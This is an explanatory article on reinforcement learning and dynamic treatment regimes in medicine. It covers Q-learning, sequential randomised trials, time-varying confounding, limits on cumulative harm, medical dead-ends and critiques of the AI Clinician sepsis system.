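Wang and Tom also point out that the estimated regime may be wrong unless the model at every stage has the right form, and a model that fits the last stage perfectly can rule out a simple model for the stage before it. Suppose the last drug harms patients with a low blood reading and helps those with a high one, and its benefit rises in a straight line with the reading. A good doctor withholds the drug below the reading where it starts to help, so a graph of the best achievable outcome against the reading bends at that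 point. One stage earlier, the patient's later reading is unknown, so the expected outcome is an average over both sides of the bend. That average is a curve, which a straight-line regression fits badly.

A-learning, a related method, models only the difference between treatments and leaves the rest of the outcome unspecified, but it needs a model of how doctors chose treatments. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) compares Q-learning with A-learning and applies both to a depression study. Machine learning can fit the curves directly, but Wang and Tom consider the resulting rules too complicated to be much use to clinicians.

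### Trials that randomise patients more than once

The most reliable data for Q-learning come from a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, which randomises the same patients again at each stage. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* describes one such trial in cancer pain. Investigators first randomly assigned patients to one or five sessions of coping-skills training. They classed patients whose pain had fallen by 30% as responders, then randomised both responders and non-responders between two options that depended on their first treatment and whether they had responded.

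Joining the results of separate trials of first and second treatments can mislead, though it might seem cheaper. Murphy shows why with invented figures for alcohol dependence. Half the patients have well-structured lives and half have chaotic ones, but nobody records which. Medication fails in 30% of each group. Talking therapy fails in 10% of the structured group and 50% of the chaotic group, so five sixths of the people it fails have chaotic lives.

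Doctors can then switch these patients to the other treatment or step up to a more intensive combination. Structured patients are abstinent on 30% of days if doctors step up and 20% if they switch, while chaotic patients are abstinent on 10% and 15%. On average, stepping up is better after medication fails (20% of days abstinent against 17.5%), but switching is better after therapy fails (15.8% against 13.3%). The results differ because the mix of structured and chaotic patients, which nobody measured, depends on which treatment failed. A rescue rate therefore has to come from patients who failed the same first treatment.

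SMARTs are still too small and short to reveal much late harm. *A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* (Egesa, Bonnett and colleagues, 2025) found 80 published up to June 2024, 35 of them complete and 45 protocols. Nearly all of them randomised patients only twice, and just 14 made comparing whole regimes a primary aim. The completed trials had a median of 360 participants and lasted a median of 12 months, whereas heart failure after anthracyclines can take decades to appear.

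The number of patients also shrinks quickly from stage to stage. With 360 patients and the recovery rates in the example above, 72 people would not recover on A and 90 would not recover on B, leaving 36 to 45 on each second drug. A system that advises every four hours makes 18 decisions in three days, far more than any trial of this size could randomise separately, so designers of such systems use past records instead.

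### When past treatment changes the patient

In patient records, doctors' treatment choices depend on how patients are doing, which depends partly on earlier treatment. James Robins worked out the consequences in 1986 in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, using the example of dangerous workplaces. Workers who become ill tend to leave, which ends their exposure, so those with the highest total exposure are the ones who stayed healthy enough to keep working. Robins used his new method to reanalyse records of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found extra deaths, including deaths from lung cancer, that standard methods had missed.

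*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes time-varying confounding, which occurs when a measurement predicts both the outcome and the next treatment, and earlier treatment affects that measurement. In its example, a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts survival and influences whether doctors start the HIV drug AZT, which in turn changes the count.

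A hypothetical drug that damages the kidneys shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 patients take it in the first month and 1,000 similar patients do not. Kidney injury develops in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. In the second month, doctors give the drug to 80% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of those with injured kidneys. Within a year, 10% of the patients with healthy kidneys and 30% of those with injured kidneys die. For simplicity, assume the second month of treatment has no effect.

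| Analysis | Deaths with the drug in both months | Deaths with the drug in neither month | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 12.9% | 16.2% | Drug protects |
| Comparison within each kidney group | 10% if healthy, 30% if injured | 10% if healthy, 30% if injured | No effect |
| Weighted comparison | 18% | 12% | Drug harms |

Only the last row is right. The direct comparison fails because doctors stopped the drug in most of the patients it had injured, so 480 of the 560 people who took it in both months have healthy kidneys. Comparing patients with the same kidney function also fails, because the drug kills by injuring the kidneys and this comparison hides that harm.

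In the weighted comparison, each patient's weight is 1 divided by the chance of receiving the treatment they received. The 80 patients who continued the drug despite injured kidneys had a 20% chance of doing so, so each counts five times and together they represent all 400 patients whose kidneys were injured after the first month. The 480 who continued with healthy kidneys had an 80% chance, so each counts 1.25 times and together they represent 600. The expected deaths are 120 in the first group and 60 in the second, or 18% of the 1,000 patients.

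Q-learning avoids the same error by using a separate model for each stage. The second-stage model includes kidney function, but the first-stage model uses only what doctors knew before the first treatment, so it does not hold the later injury fixed.

Weighting works less well over long sequences. A few patients with very unlikely treatments can dominate the result, and the standard method uses only patients whose treatment matched the policy at every step. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time at each step, only about 1.8% of patients will match it through 18 steps. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Si, Stephens and Moodie, 2025) proposes giving partial weight to patients who nearly match, which makes estimates steadier but adds some bias.

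### When records can stand in for a trial

These methods recover the true effect of a regime only under four assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded outcome is the one the recorded treatment would produce | "One litre of fluid" covers both a ten-minute and an eight-hour infusion, or the patient never took the tablets |
| No interference | One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome | Vaccinating one person protects others |
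| Positivity | Every treatment under comparison has some chance of being given to patients with each history | Doctors never give more of a drug to patients above its lifetime ceiling |
| No unmeasured confounding | Among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to their prospects | A doctor withholds fluid because the patient looks worse than the readings suggest, and writes nothing down |

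A designer can check positivity by counting how often doctors gave each treatment to similar patients. Murphy restricts the search for the best regime to treatments that could occur in the data, which is a sensible rule for any system that learns from records. Unmeasured confounding is harder to handle because no one can tell from the observed data whether it is present, as Robins and colleagues point out. A SMART rules out this confounding by assigning treatments at random.

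Records can also be good enough to compare fixed treatment schedules but not rules that respond to the patient. In an example from *Causal Inference*, the database omits a scheduled clinic visit that affected both the patient's treatment and the next CD4 measurement. An analyst can still estimate the effect of always treating, but not the effect of treating when the CD4 count is low, which is the kind of estimate a treatment recommendation system needs.

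Wang and Tom also assume, for simplicity, that everyone has the same decision times and that nobody dies or drops out before the end. Neither assumption holds in intensive care records. Zhao and colleagues warn against starting follow-up at the first scan after treatment, because patients had to survive until the scan to be counted, and the analysis then attributes that survival to the treatment. They recommend starting follow-up when every option being compared is still open.

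### What history the state must carry

The rules of a treatment regime can use a patient's whole history, whereas reinforcement learning systems usually use only the state, which is supposed to contain everything that affects what happens next. A designer can test a state by imagining two patients who share it but have different pasts. If the same treatment would lead to different outcomes for them, the state is missing something relevant. A state that leaves out the lifetime dose of doxorubicin fails this test, even if it includes blood counts and heart scans.

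For most rows of the harm table, it is enough to add a few numbers to the state, such as the dose to date, the time since the last dose and the trend in kidney function. The state should also include the age of each reading. Dialysis clinics typically measure calcium and phosphorus monthly but parathyroid hormone only quarterly, according to Thompson and colleagues, while the drugs act within days to weeks. A hormone reading may therefore date from before the last two dose changes.

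If the system used each patient's entire history, hardly any two patients would match. A blood marker with five levels and a yes-or-no treatment give ten combinations a month, or a trillion possible histories in a year. The system therefore needs either hand-picked summaries or a model that learns to compress the history.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned summary to schedule abiraterone, a drug for advanced prostate cancer. Continuous treatment removes the drug-sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones to grow without competition. An existing protocol called AT50 pauses the drug when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, falls below half its original value, and restarts it when PSA returns to the original value. In a pilot trial of AT50 with 17 patients, the median time before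 the cancer progressed was more than double that of a comparison group on continuous treatment.

PSA reflects the total number of cancer cells but doesn't show how many are resistant. Its rise and fall in earlier rounds of treatment gives some indication of that, so Xie and colleagues trained a neural network on the full sequence of PSA readings and treatments. They tested it on 1,000 simulated patients over 65 four-week months and measured the time until the tumour was 20% larger than at the start. The average was 50.35 months with the learned policy, 29.58 with AT50 and 15.81 with continuous treatment. Under the learned policy, patients received the drug in 30.3% of months, about as often as under AT50.

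Memory may account for only part of this gain, because the researchers also tuned the learned policy to the simulator, whereas AT50 has two fixed thresholds. The result also depends heavily on how progression is defined. When the researchers counted tumour growth only while patients were on the drug, the learned policy averaged 53.79 months and AT50 averaged 52.60. A rule that withheld the drug whenever allowed did as well as the learned policy.

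Random errors of up to about 20% in PSA readings reduced the learned policy's average to 32.96 months and AT50's to 16.46. Training the learned policy with such errors raised its average to 44.49 months when readings contained errors, but lowered it by about four months when they were exact. The simulator is based on data from 32 patients. The reward counts only months without progression, so the policy is not directly trained to avoid the drug's side effects.

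### How far ahead to count

With two stages, a designer can simply use the final outcome. Over hundreds of steps, reinforcement learning systems usually add up rewards along the way and shrink later ones by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. A factor of 0.99 discounts rewards by only 1% per step, so its effect over a given period depends on the length of a step.

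| Length of one step | Weight of an event 120 hours away | Weight of an event 30 days away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 0.07% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 16% |
| 1 day | 95% | 74% |

Suppose a system with hourly steps earns 1 point for each hour of normal blood pressure and loses 100 points if the patient dies. A death 30 days away then counts for only 0.07 points today, about one-fourteenth as much as one good hour now. Two systems with the same discount factor can treat late harm quite differently because their designers divided the records into different time steps.

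A system with hourly steps needs a discount factor of about 0.99992 to give an injury a year away half its full weight. A designer can also set the factor to 1 and stop counting at a fixed date. Either choice makes learning harder, because the estimated value of one decision then depends on everything that happened for months afterwards, much of it due to chance. Neither choice lets the system learn about later injuries if the records end at discharge.

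For a harm with a known dose curve, the designer can instead penalize each exposure immediately for the later injury it is expected to cause. In the 2003 doxorubicin estimates, heart failure risk rises from 4.7% at a total of 400 mg per square metre to 15.7% at 500. Splitting that increase evenly between two doses of 50 mg per square metre gives each an immediate penalty equal to about 5.5 percentage points of risk, even if the disease appears years later. A large enough expected benefit could still outweigh the penalty, so a designer who wants a firm limit on the total dose has to set it separately.

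## Setting limits on accumulated harm

Safe limits on single decisions add up to a safe course of treatment only under a narrow condition, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, state exactly. In their setting, treatment has T stages. At stage t the patient gains a benefit Y_t and suffers a harm R_t, and the designer caps the average harm at that stage at τ_t. The task is to find the rules that

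maximise E[Y₁ + … + Y_T] subject to E[R₁] ≤ τ₁, …, E[R_T] ≤ τ_T.

### The acute-risk assumption

Backward induction would normally solve this, but the limits get in its way. The method chooses the last rule first. If earlier treatments affect the harm at the last stage, nobody can check the last rule against its limit without knowing the earlier rules, which do not exist yet. Liu and colleagues remove the difficulty with the acute-risk assumption:

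R_t(a₁, …, a_t) = R_t(a_t)

One assumption is that the harm a given patient would suffer at stage t depends on that stage's treatment, a_t, and not on any earlier treatment, though it may differ between patients. Under this assumption and the usual ones about the data, a designer can provably find the best regime that meets every limit by working backwards and applying only the current stage's limit at each step. If the harm does depend on earlier treatments, the actual risk can be higher or lower than the limit.

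The main example is type 2 diabetes, where intensive insulin treatment can cause dangerously low blood sugar. If treatment stages are months apart, it is reasonable to assume that the current treatment caused an episode. If they are an hour apart, that assumption fails because doses overlap. The assumption also fails for heart damage from doxorubicin, however far apart the stages are.

A drug can meet a harm limit at every stage of a trial and still exceed it under the treatment regime derived from that trial. Suppose a drug injures 1% of patients who take it for the first time and 7% of those who have had it before, and the limit is 5% at each stage. A trial gives the drug to a random half of its patients at the first stage and randomises everyone again at the second. Half of those who receive it at the second stage are taking it for the first time, so their injury rate is (1% + 7%)/2 =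 4%, and both stages meet the limit. If the drug is beneficial each time, the resulting regime gives it to everyone twice, and the injury rate at the second stage rises to 7%, above the limit.

The 4% estimate was correct for the trial's patients, but the regime then produced a different group, all of whom had already had a dose. With a drug that patients come to tolerate, the estimate would instead be too high, and the regime might withhold a safe second dose.

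### Small risks, many decisions

Even where the acute-risk assumption holds, limits on each stage leave the total free to grow. If each of n decisions carries a risk p, and the events are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 2% risk at each of 30 decisions gives 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%.

| Decisions | Chance of at least one event at 2% each | Risk per decision that keeps the total at 5% |
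|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 18 (every four hours for three days) | 30% | 0.28% |
| 30 | 45% | 0.17% |
| 120 (hourly for five days) | 91% | 0.04% |

The 45% figure assumes that injuries from different decisions are independent. The share of patients ever injured could be as low as 2%, if the same patients are vulnerable every time, or as high as 60%, if no patient is injured twice. A designer who does not know how the injuries overlap can plan for the worst case by dividing the total allowance by the number of decisions. For a 5% total and 30 decisions, the limit is again about 0.17% per decision.

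Such a small limit may rule out every useful drug and is hard to verify. Even a study with no injuries would need about 1,800 patients to exclude a risk above 0.17% with 95% confidence. Most of the alternatives therefore deal with the total directly.

### A price on harm

The simplest alternative is to subtract harm from the reward and maximise

E[(Y₁ − λR₁) + … + (Y_T − λR_T)],

where λ is the amount of benefit that one unit of harm cancels. Standard reinforcement learning can handle this without the acute-risk assumption, provided that the state records the earlier treatments that matter. But Liu and colleagues object that the choice of weights is often subjective and that the resulting rules cannot strictly control risk.

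In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) measured the effect of such a penalty in simulated cancer trials. To find the highest acceptable dose, the software decides whether to raise, lower or keep the dose for the next three patients. A correct final recommendation adds 1 point to its score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each serious toxic reaction subtracts 0.05. With these weights, 40 toxic reactions cancel the 2-point gain from turning a wrong recommendation into a right one.

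| Method | Toxic reactions per trial | Correct final dose |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with penalty | 6.5 to 7.0 | 56% to 57% |
| Four conventional designs | 8.2 to 8.4 | 59% to 60% |
| Learned policy without penalty | 9.1 to 9.8 | 60% to 61% |

When an acceptable dose existed, the penalty also made the software stop more trials early, 2% to 4% compared with less than 1% without it. These reactions are added up across all participants in a trial, so the experiment shows the penalty's drawbacks but not how well it controls damage that builds up in one person.

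A penalty covers only the outcomes its designer includes. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), which describes a dosing system trained on 47,144 intensive care stays, notes that earlier systems for sedatives and painkillers did not account for mortality.

The shape of the penalty also matters. Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, use a penalty that rises faster as side effects get heavier. At their main settings, the penalty is 0.27 points for a burden of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a full point for a burden of 1. They apply it to each stage separately, so the penalties for two stages at 0.5 add up to 0.54 points, about half the penalty for a single stage at 1. Adding the penalties this way makes sense for a side effect that fades between stages, but it can understate damage that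 lasts.

### A limit on the total

In a second paper, *Controlling Cumulative Adverse Risk in Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens* (2024), Liu's group replaces the separate limits with a cumulative risk constraint:

maximise E[Y₁ + … + Y_T] subject to E[R₁ + … + R_T] ≤ τ.

They solve it with a Lagrange function, which turns the limit back into a price:

E[ΣY_t] − λ(E[ΣR_t] − τ).

For any fixed λ, this is the same as the penalty method. Here, though, the designer states the limit in clinical terms, such as five injuries per 100 patients, and the computation searches for the λ that achieves it. The group tested the method on simulated data and on records from a two-stage diabetes trial.

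A limit on the average patient's risk can protect individuals poorly. Suppose the first dose of the two-dose drug helps 10 patients in 100 and the second helps another 6. Giving everyone both doses causes 1 + 7 = 8 injuries per 100 patients, which exceeds a limit of 5. The best regime under the average limit gives everyone the first dose and 57% of patients the second, which meets the limit with 1 + 0.57 × 7 = 5 injuries per 100. But the patients who receive both doses still each face a total risk of 8%.

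Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Restricted Outcome Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes of Schizophrenia*, set a limit for each patient instead. For patient i, the predicted side effects over all stages must satisfy

r₁(i) + … + r_T(i) ≤ τ_i.

They applied it to weight gain in an American trial of antipsychotic drugs, in which patients on olanzapine gained an average of 10.1 pounds. Compared with other methods, their treatment rules reduced estimated weight gain by at least 22.5% and improved symptoms by at least 26.3%. Both figures are estimates from the old trial's data, because no patients have been treated under these rules.

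A limit for each patient applies to predicted harm, so the actual harm can still exceed it if the patient's body reacts unusually. For some patients, every available drug may exceed the limit, and the designer then has to decide whether to relax the limit or offer no treatment.

### Carrying the remaining allowance in the state

Zhu and colleagues write that dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction, cannot handle one total limit across all stages. They therefore estimate the rules for every stage at once. Dynamic programming can handle such a limit, though, if the state includes how much of the allowance is left. Call this amount b. Each treatment a has a known charge c(s, a) in state s, and after each decision

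new b = old b − c(s, a).

The value of a state then depends on b as well:

V_t(s, b) = the largest value of r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′, b − c(s, a))] over treatments with c(s, a) ≤ b.

Here r is the reward, and s′ is the patient's next state. This is a strict form of constrained decision process, a sequential decision problem with a limit on total harm. The more common form limits only the average total.

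The method works best when the quantity counted against the limit is a dose, because the system has that figure in advance. Suppose the lifetime ceiling for doxorubicin is 550 mg per square metre and a patient has already received 300 at another hospital. She can receive 250 more, enough for four doses of 60. If the other hospital's record is missing, the system will start from the full 550, permit nine doses and take her total to 840.

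A fixed lifetime-dose rule is the simplest limit. It needs no training data, and a pharmacist can check it by hand. But the ceiling doesn't affect treatment until the patient reaches it, while a planner with b in its state can hold back doses in case the cancer returns. A single ceiling also doesn't account for differences between patients, and Swain and colleagues' estimates suggest that 550 is high for those without dexrazoxane.

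The amount deducted from the allowance can also be a predicted risk. With an allowance of 5%, the first dose of the two-dose drug uses 1% and leaves 4%. The second dose would use 7%, so the system refuses it. The table compares this result with the other methods.

| Method | Who gets the second dose | Patients helped per 100 | Injuries per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit at each stage, estimated from the trial | Everyone | 16 | 8 |
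| Penalty of half a patient helped per injury | Everyone | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty of one patient helped per injury | Nobody | 10 | 1 |
| Average total of 5 injuries per 100 | 57% | 13.4 | 5 |
| 5% allowance for each patient | Nobody | 10 | 1 |

The individual allowance results in 3.4 fewer successful treatments per 100 than the average limit. It also requires more data. Dividing the allowance into 20 levels multiplies the number of states by 20, and the records will contain few patients close to the limit because doctors avoid it. When the charges are predicted risks, the protection depends on how accurate the predictions are.

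### Medical dead-ends

All these methods require someone to name and measure the harm. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) instead try to learn from past deaths which treatments to avoid. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead-end or immediate death, a policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time.

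To estimate these probabilities, they train one model with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Call its value for treatment a in state s Q_D(s, a). If the model were perfect, −Q_D would be the smallest achievable probability of death after that treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. The safety rule is

probability of choosing a in state s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

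A second model, rewarded only for recovery, serves as a check on the first.

The team used records of 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Every four hours, the system evaluated 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It raised a red flag for a patient when the median estimated risk of death across those treatments was at least 25% and the second model's median estimated chance of recovery was at most 75%.

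Forty-eight hours before death, the system flagged 2.7% of the patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because only about one patient in ten in the test group died, these rates imply that roughly two in five flagged patients survived. Longer warnings separated the groups better. Red flags lasted more than eight hours in 32.6% of patients who died and 0.5% of survivors.

Fatemi and colleagues also report that more than 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death were harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply just before the first flags. This could mean that the treatment harmed patients or that doctors were responding to patients who were already deteriorating. The team left this causal question for later work and did not test the system at another hospital.

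A red flag at an estimated 25% risk also does not prove that death is unavoidable, and the team warns against reading it that way. Their definition of death includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. A state can therefore look hopeless partly because doctors tended to stop treatment in that state. Recovery is defined as leaving intensive care, so the system does not account for any later injury.

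Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average forecast with the average of the worst forecasts, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a level of 10%, CVaR averages only the worst tenth of the predicted outcomes. On sepsis records, their system gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%. Some of that gain follows from the definition, because CVaR is never better than the overall average and so crosses the same threshold at least as early, for survivors as well as for patients who die.

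CVaR is harder to use for choosing treatments. One widely used method of planning with CVaR adds a variable to the state. Lei and Qu cite a 2023 proof by Hau and colleagues that this method can miss the best policy, however finely the designer divides that variable.

Some dangers are known well enough to set fixed limits. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) describes a sepsis system that must keep blood oxygen saturation at or above 92% and urine output at or above 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour. A separate "guardian" blocks treatments that differ too much from those recorded for patients in the same state, because the model's predictions for such treatments are unreliable. The guardian could help enforce a lifetime dose limit, since few patients in the records exceed it, but only if the state includes the total dose.

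### When the learned limit does not hold

A treatment regime trained under a constraint may still violate it. Lei and Qu's 2026 method maximises a chosen percentile of the benefit, such as the 10th to help patients who respond badly, while limiting average total side effects over two stages. By default, each limit is 15% below the average under the treatment patients actually received, so it is a target for improvement, not a clinical safety threshold.

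They prove that violations of the limits shrink towards zero as the number of patients grows. With 500 simulated patients, however, the constrained version kept a given side effect within its limit in only about 10% to 21% of runs across the simulated settings. In the setting with two treatments, that was still better than every rival method. In the setting with four, two simpler methods met the limits more often, up to 30% of the time, but their patients benefited less.

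Lei and Qu also applied the method to past records from 3,683 courses of depression treatment and 16,265 sepsis patients. For depression, the burden counts new diagnoses of 12 kinds of side effect. For sepsis, it combines low blood pressure with high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| Records and percentile maximised | Average burden without a limit | Average burden with a limit |
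|---|---|---|
| Depression, 10th | 0.164 | 0.293 |
| Depression, 25th | 0.170 | 0.341 |
| Sepsis, 75th | 0.192 | 0.215 |
| Sepsis, 90th | 0.215 | 0.199 |

In three of the four comparisons, the version with a limit carried more risk than the version that ignored risk. The sepsis differences are small compared with the variation between random splits of the data, but the depression differences are large, and the constrained regime also relieved symptoms less. Lei and Qu describe the constrained sepsis regime as performing well at the 90th percentile, which is true of the last row. A designer should still test the finished regime against its limit on data not used in training.

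Even when the limit holds, the sepsis analysis is a weak safeguard for two reasons. Maximising the 75th or 90th percentile favours strong recoveries and can leave out the patients who do worst. The limit also applies to the average over the population, as Lei and Qu acknowledge, so low risk in one group can offset high risk in another.

### Harm between decisions

A patient who is safe at noon and at four o'clock may have been in danger at two. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, therefore set a limit α on the chance of leaving the safe range at any moment during treatment. Their system chooses both the treatment and the time of the next check. At each check, it requires

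current reading + largest likely rise before the next check ≤ limit.

If the limit is 8.5 and the reading could rise by 1.5 before the next check, the current reading must be no higher than 7. The margin must be wider when checks are further apart.

The proof uses the same arithmetic as dividing an allowance among decisions. In each interval, either the requirement can fail or the patient can change more than expected. If each has a probability of at most ε, the total over K intervals is at most 2Kε, so the designer needs

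ε ≤ α/(2K).

For a total risk of 5% over eight intervals, each probability must be no more than 0.31%. The events do not have to be independent. To cover a cumulative dose, the designer would have to include the running total among the readings.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, mainly on a model of a single sepsis patient. They allowed eight checks and ran each method 500 times.

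| Learning algorithm | Safe runs, system chooses when to check | Safe runs, evenly spaced checks |
|---|---|---|
| CPO (with safety limit) | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO (with safety limit) | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC (no safety limit) | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO (no safety limit) | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Flexible timing of checks and a safety limit each did little without the other. Wang and colleagues counted lactate below 8.5 mmol per litre as safe, though they note that levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. They also replaced the margin from the proof with a constant one to keep training stable, so the mathematical guarantee does not strictly cover the system they tested. The average SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, differed only modestly between methods. Under CPO, it was 7.85 with flexible timing and 8.15 with evenly spaced checks.

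The same group's *MedGym* (2026), a benchmark for comparing treatment policies, uses a stricter lactate limit of 4 and many more simulated patients. The researchers built a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients and tested policies on 70 of them. They trained one kind of policy on a model of the whole population, another on a model of similar patients, and a third on the test patient's own simulator.

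| Policy trained on | Timing of checks | Average SOFA score | Time with lactate below 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | Fixed | 7.96 | 89.2% |
| Whole population | Flexible | 7.45 | 89.4% |
| Similar patients | Fixed | 7.23 | 91.5% |
| Similar patients | Flexible | 7.16 | 88.4% |
| The patient's own simulator | Fixed | 6.41 | 97.5% |
| The patient's own simulator | Flexible | 6.20 | 96.0% |

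Flexible timing improved the organ-failure score in all three pairs but reduced the time in the safe range in two of them, although safety varied widely between patients. The large safety gain in the single-patient study did not recur in this test, which used a different algorithm and measure. The individual policies show the most that personalisation could achieve, since no hospital can fit a simulator to a patient's whole stay before treating them.

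Requiring a high percentage of time in range is also less strict than requiring that a patient never leave the range. Over the 96 simulated hours, 97.5% time in range still means about two and a half hours above the lactate limit. The simulations also end long before most of the delayed injuries in the harm table would appear.

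## Sepsis treatment: what the systems learned and what critics found

Researchers tried several of the methods above on sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis became the usual test case partly because it kills many people. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality above 40% in septic shock. Doctors also adjust the treatment many times in a few days and disagree about how to do it. Large public databases record those adjustments, so a team can train a policy without a hospital of its own.

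### How the two main treatments help and harm

Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, above 65 mm Hg. They first give fluid into a vein, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient). If the pressure stays low, they add a vasopressor. The right balance between fluid and vasopressors is unsettled. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that recent trials have not shown either generous or restrictive early fluid to be better.

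Fluid fills the circulation, so the heart can pump more blood with each beat. But sepsis makes small blood vessels leaky, and over the following hours much of the fluid seeps into the tissues. In the lungs, it makes it harder for oxygen to reach the blood. In other organs, the swelling presses on small vessels and slows the blood flow that the fluid was meant to restore. One litre may do no noticeable damage, and the harm depends largely on the total amount of fluid given.

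A vasopressor raises blood pressure within minutes and adds little fluid. High doses can narrow vessels so much that the fingers or gut receive too little blood, and some vasopressors disturb the heart's rhythm. In a patient who is short of fluid, the drug can return blood pressure to normal while blood flow to the tissues stays poor. Blood pressure is therefore only a surrogate outcome, and a system rewarded for improving it could learn to overuse fluids or vasopressors.

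Even the running total of a patient's fluid is hard to get right, because electronic records miss what is lost through sweat and breath. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that such gaps could lead software to advise more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with it. Software might also withhold fluid from someone who needs it, because unrecorded losses make the balance look higher than it is.

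### How the AI Clinician learned

A team at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018 as a proof of concept. It developed the system on 17,083 stays in MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and tested it on 79,073 stays in 128 other American intensive care units. The design had five main parts:

- up to 72 hours of data per patient, in four-hour steps
- 750 states, which a clustering algorithm made by grouping similar four-hour summaries of 48 measurements
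- 25 actions, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor
- a reward of +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with nothing in between
- a discount factor of 0.99 per step

The software counted how often each treatment led from one state to another. It used those frequencies to calculate which treatment had the highest expected reward in each state, excluding any that doctors had used fewer than five times in that state.

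This reward helps detect delayed harm because it counts late deaths. A death on day 80 happens long after the 72 hours of data, but the system attaches it to the last step, and discounting over 18 steps leaves it with 83% of its weight. However, a survivor with permanently damaged kidneys earns the same +100 as one who recovers fully.

The state represents accumulation less well. Fluid balance is only one of the 48 measurements, so two patients whose balances differ by several litres can be put in the same group, and the model then treats them as identical.

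In the test hospitals, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Under its policy, patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Its developers estimated the value of the policy at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

The estimate of 84.5 was a reason for suspicion. If a share m of patients die, the average reward before discounting is

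100(1 − m) − 100m = 100 − 200m.

A value of 84.5 then corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, or lower after accounting for the discount, compared with 16.4% in the test hospitals. For this estimate to be right, better doses of two familiar treatments would have had to prevent at least half of the deaths, in a disease where trials of new treatments had failed for more than a decade.

### Too little treatment for the sickest

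Three of the developers already knew how such a policy could go wrong, because they had co-written *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). In that study, similar policies trained on data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores.

Doctors treat the sickest patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. Almost no one that sick goes untreated, which violates the positivity assumption. The data therefore contain many bad outcomes after heavy treatment and almost nothing about withholding it. The algorithm then rates the rarely tried option above the one with a known poor record.

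The same team saw the opposite error with a system that could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator. The system recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors used it. It could identify patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, looked at advice for individual patients. The original code was not yet public, so they rebuilt the system from its published description. In one record, the patient's blood pressure was below 65 for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and the rebuilt system recommended no treatment.

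Jeter and colleagues partly blame the reward, which comes only at the end and so gives the system no direct credit for correcting low blood pressure. They also object to summarizing patient data in four-hour steps. Suppose a patient's pressure collapses, a doctor starts a vasopressor and the pressure recovers, all within one step. The summary may show a normal average pressure together with a vasopressor dose, and the system could learn to give the drug to people whose pressure is normal.

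One patient's chart from a rebuilt system is weak evidence about the original. The rebuilt version used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments and 40% of whom died. The obvious remedy, adding points for blood pressure, would also reward the harmful third litre of fluid in the septic shock example.

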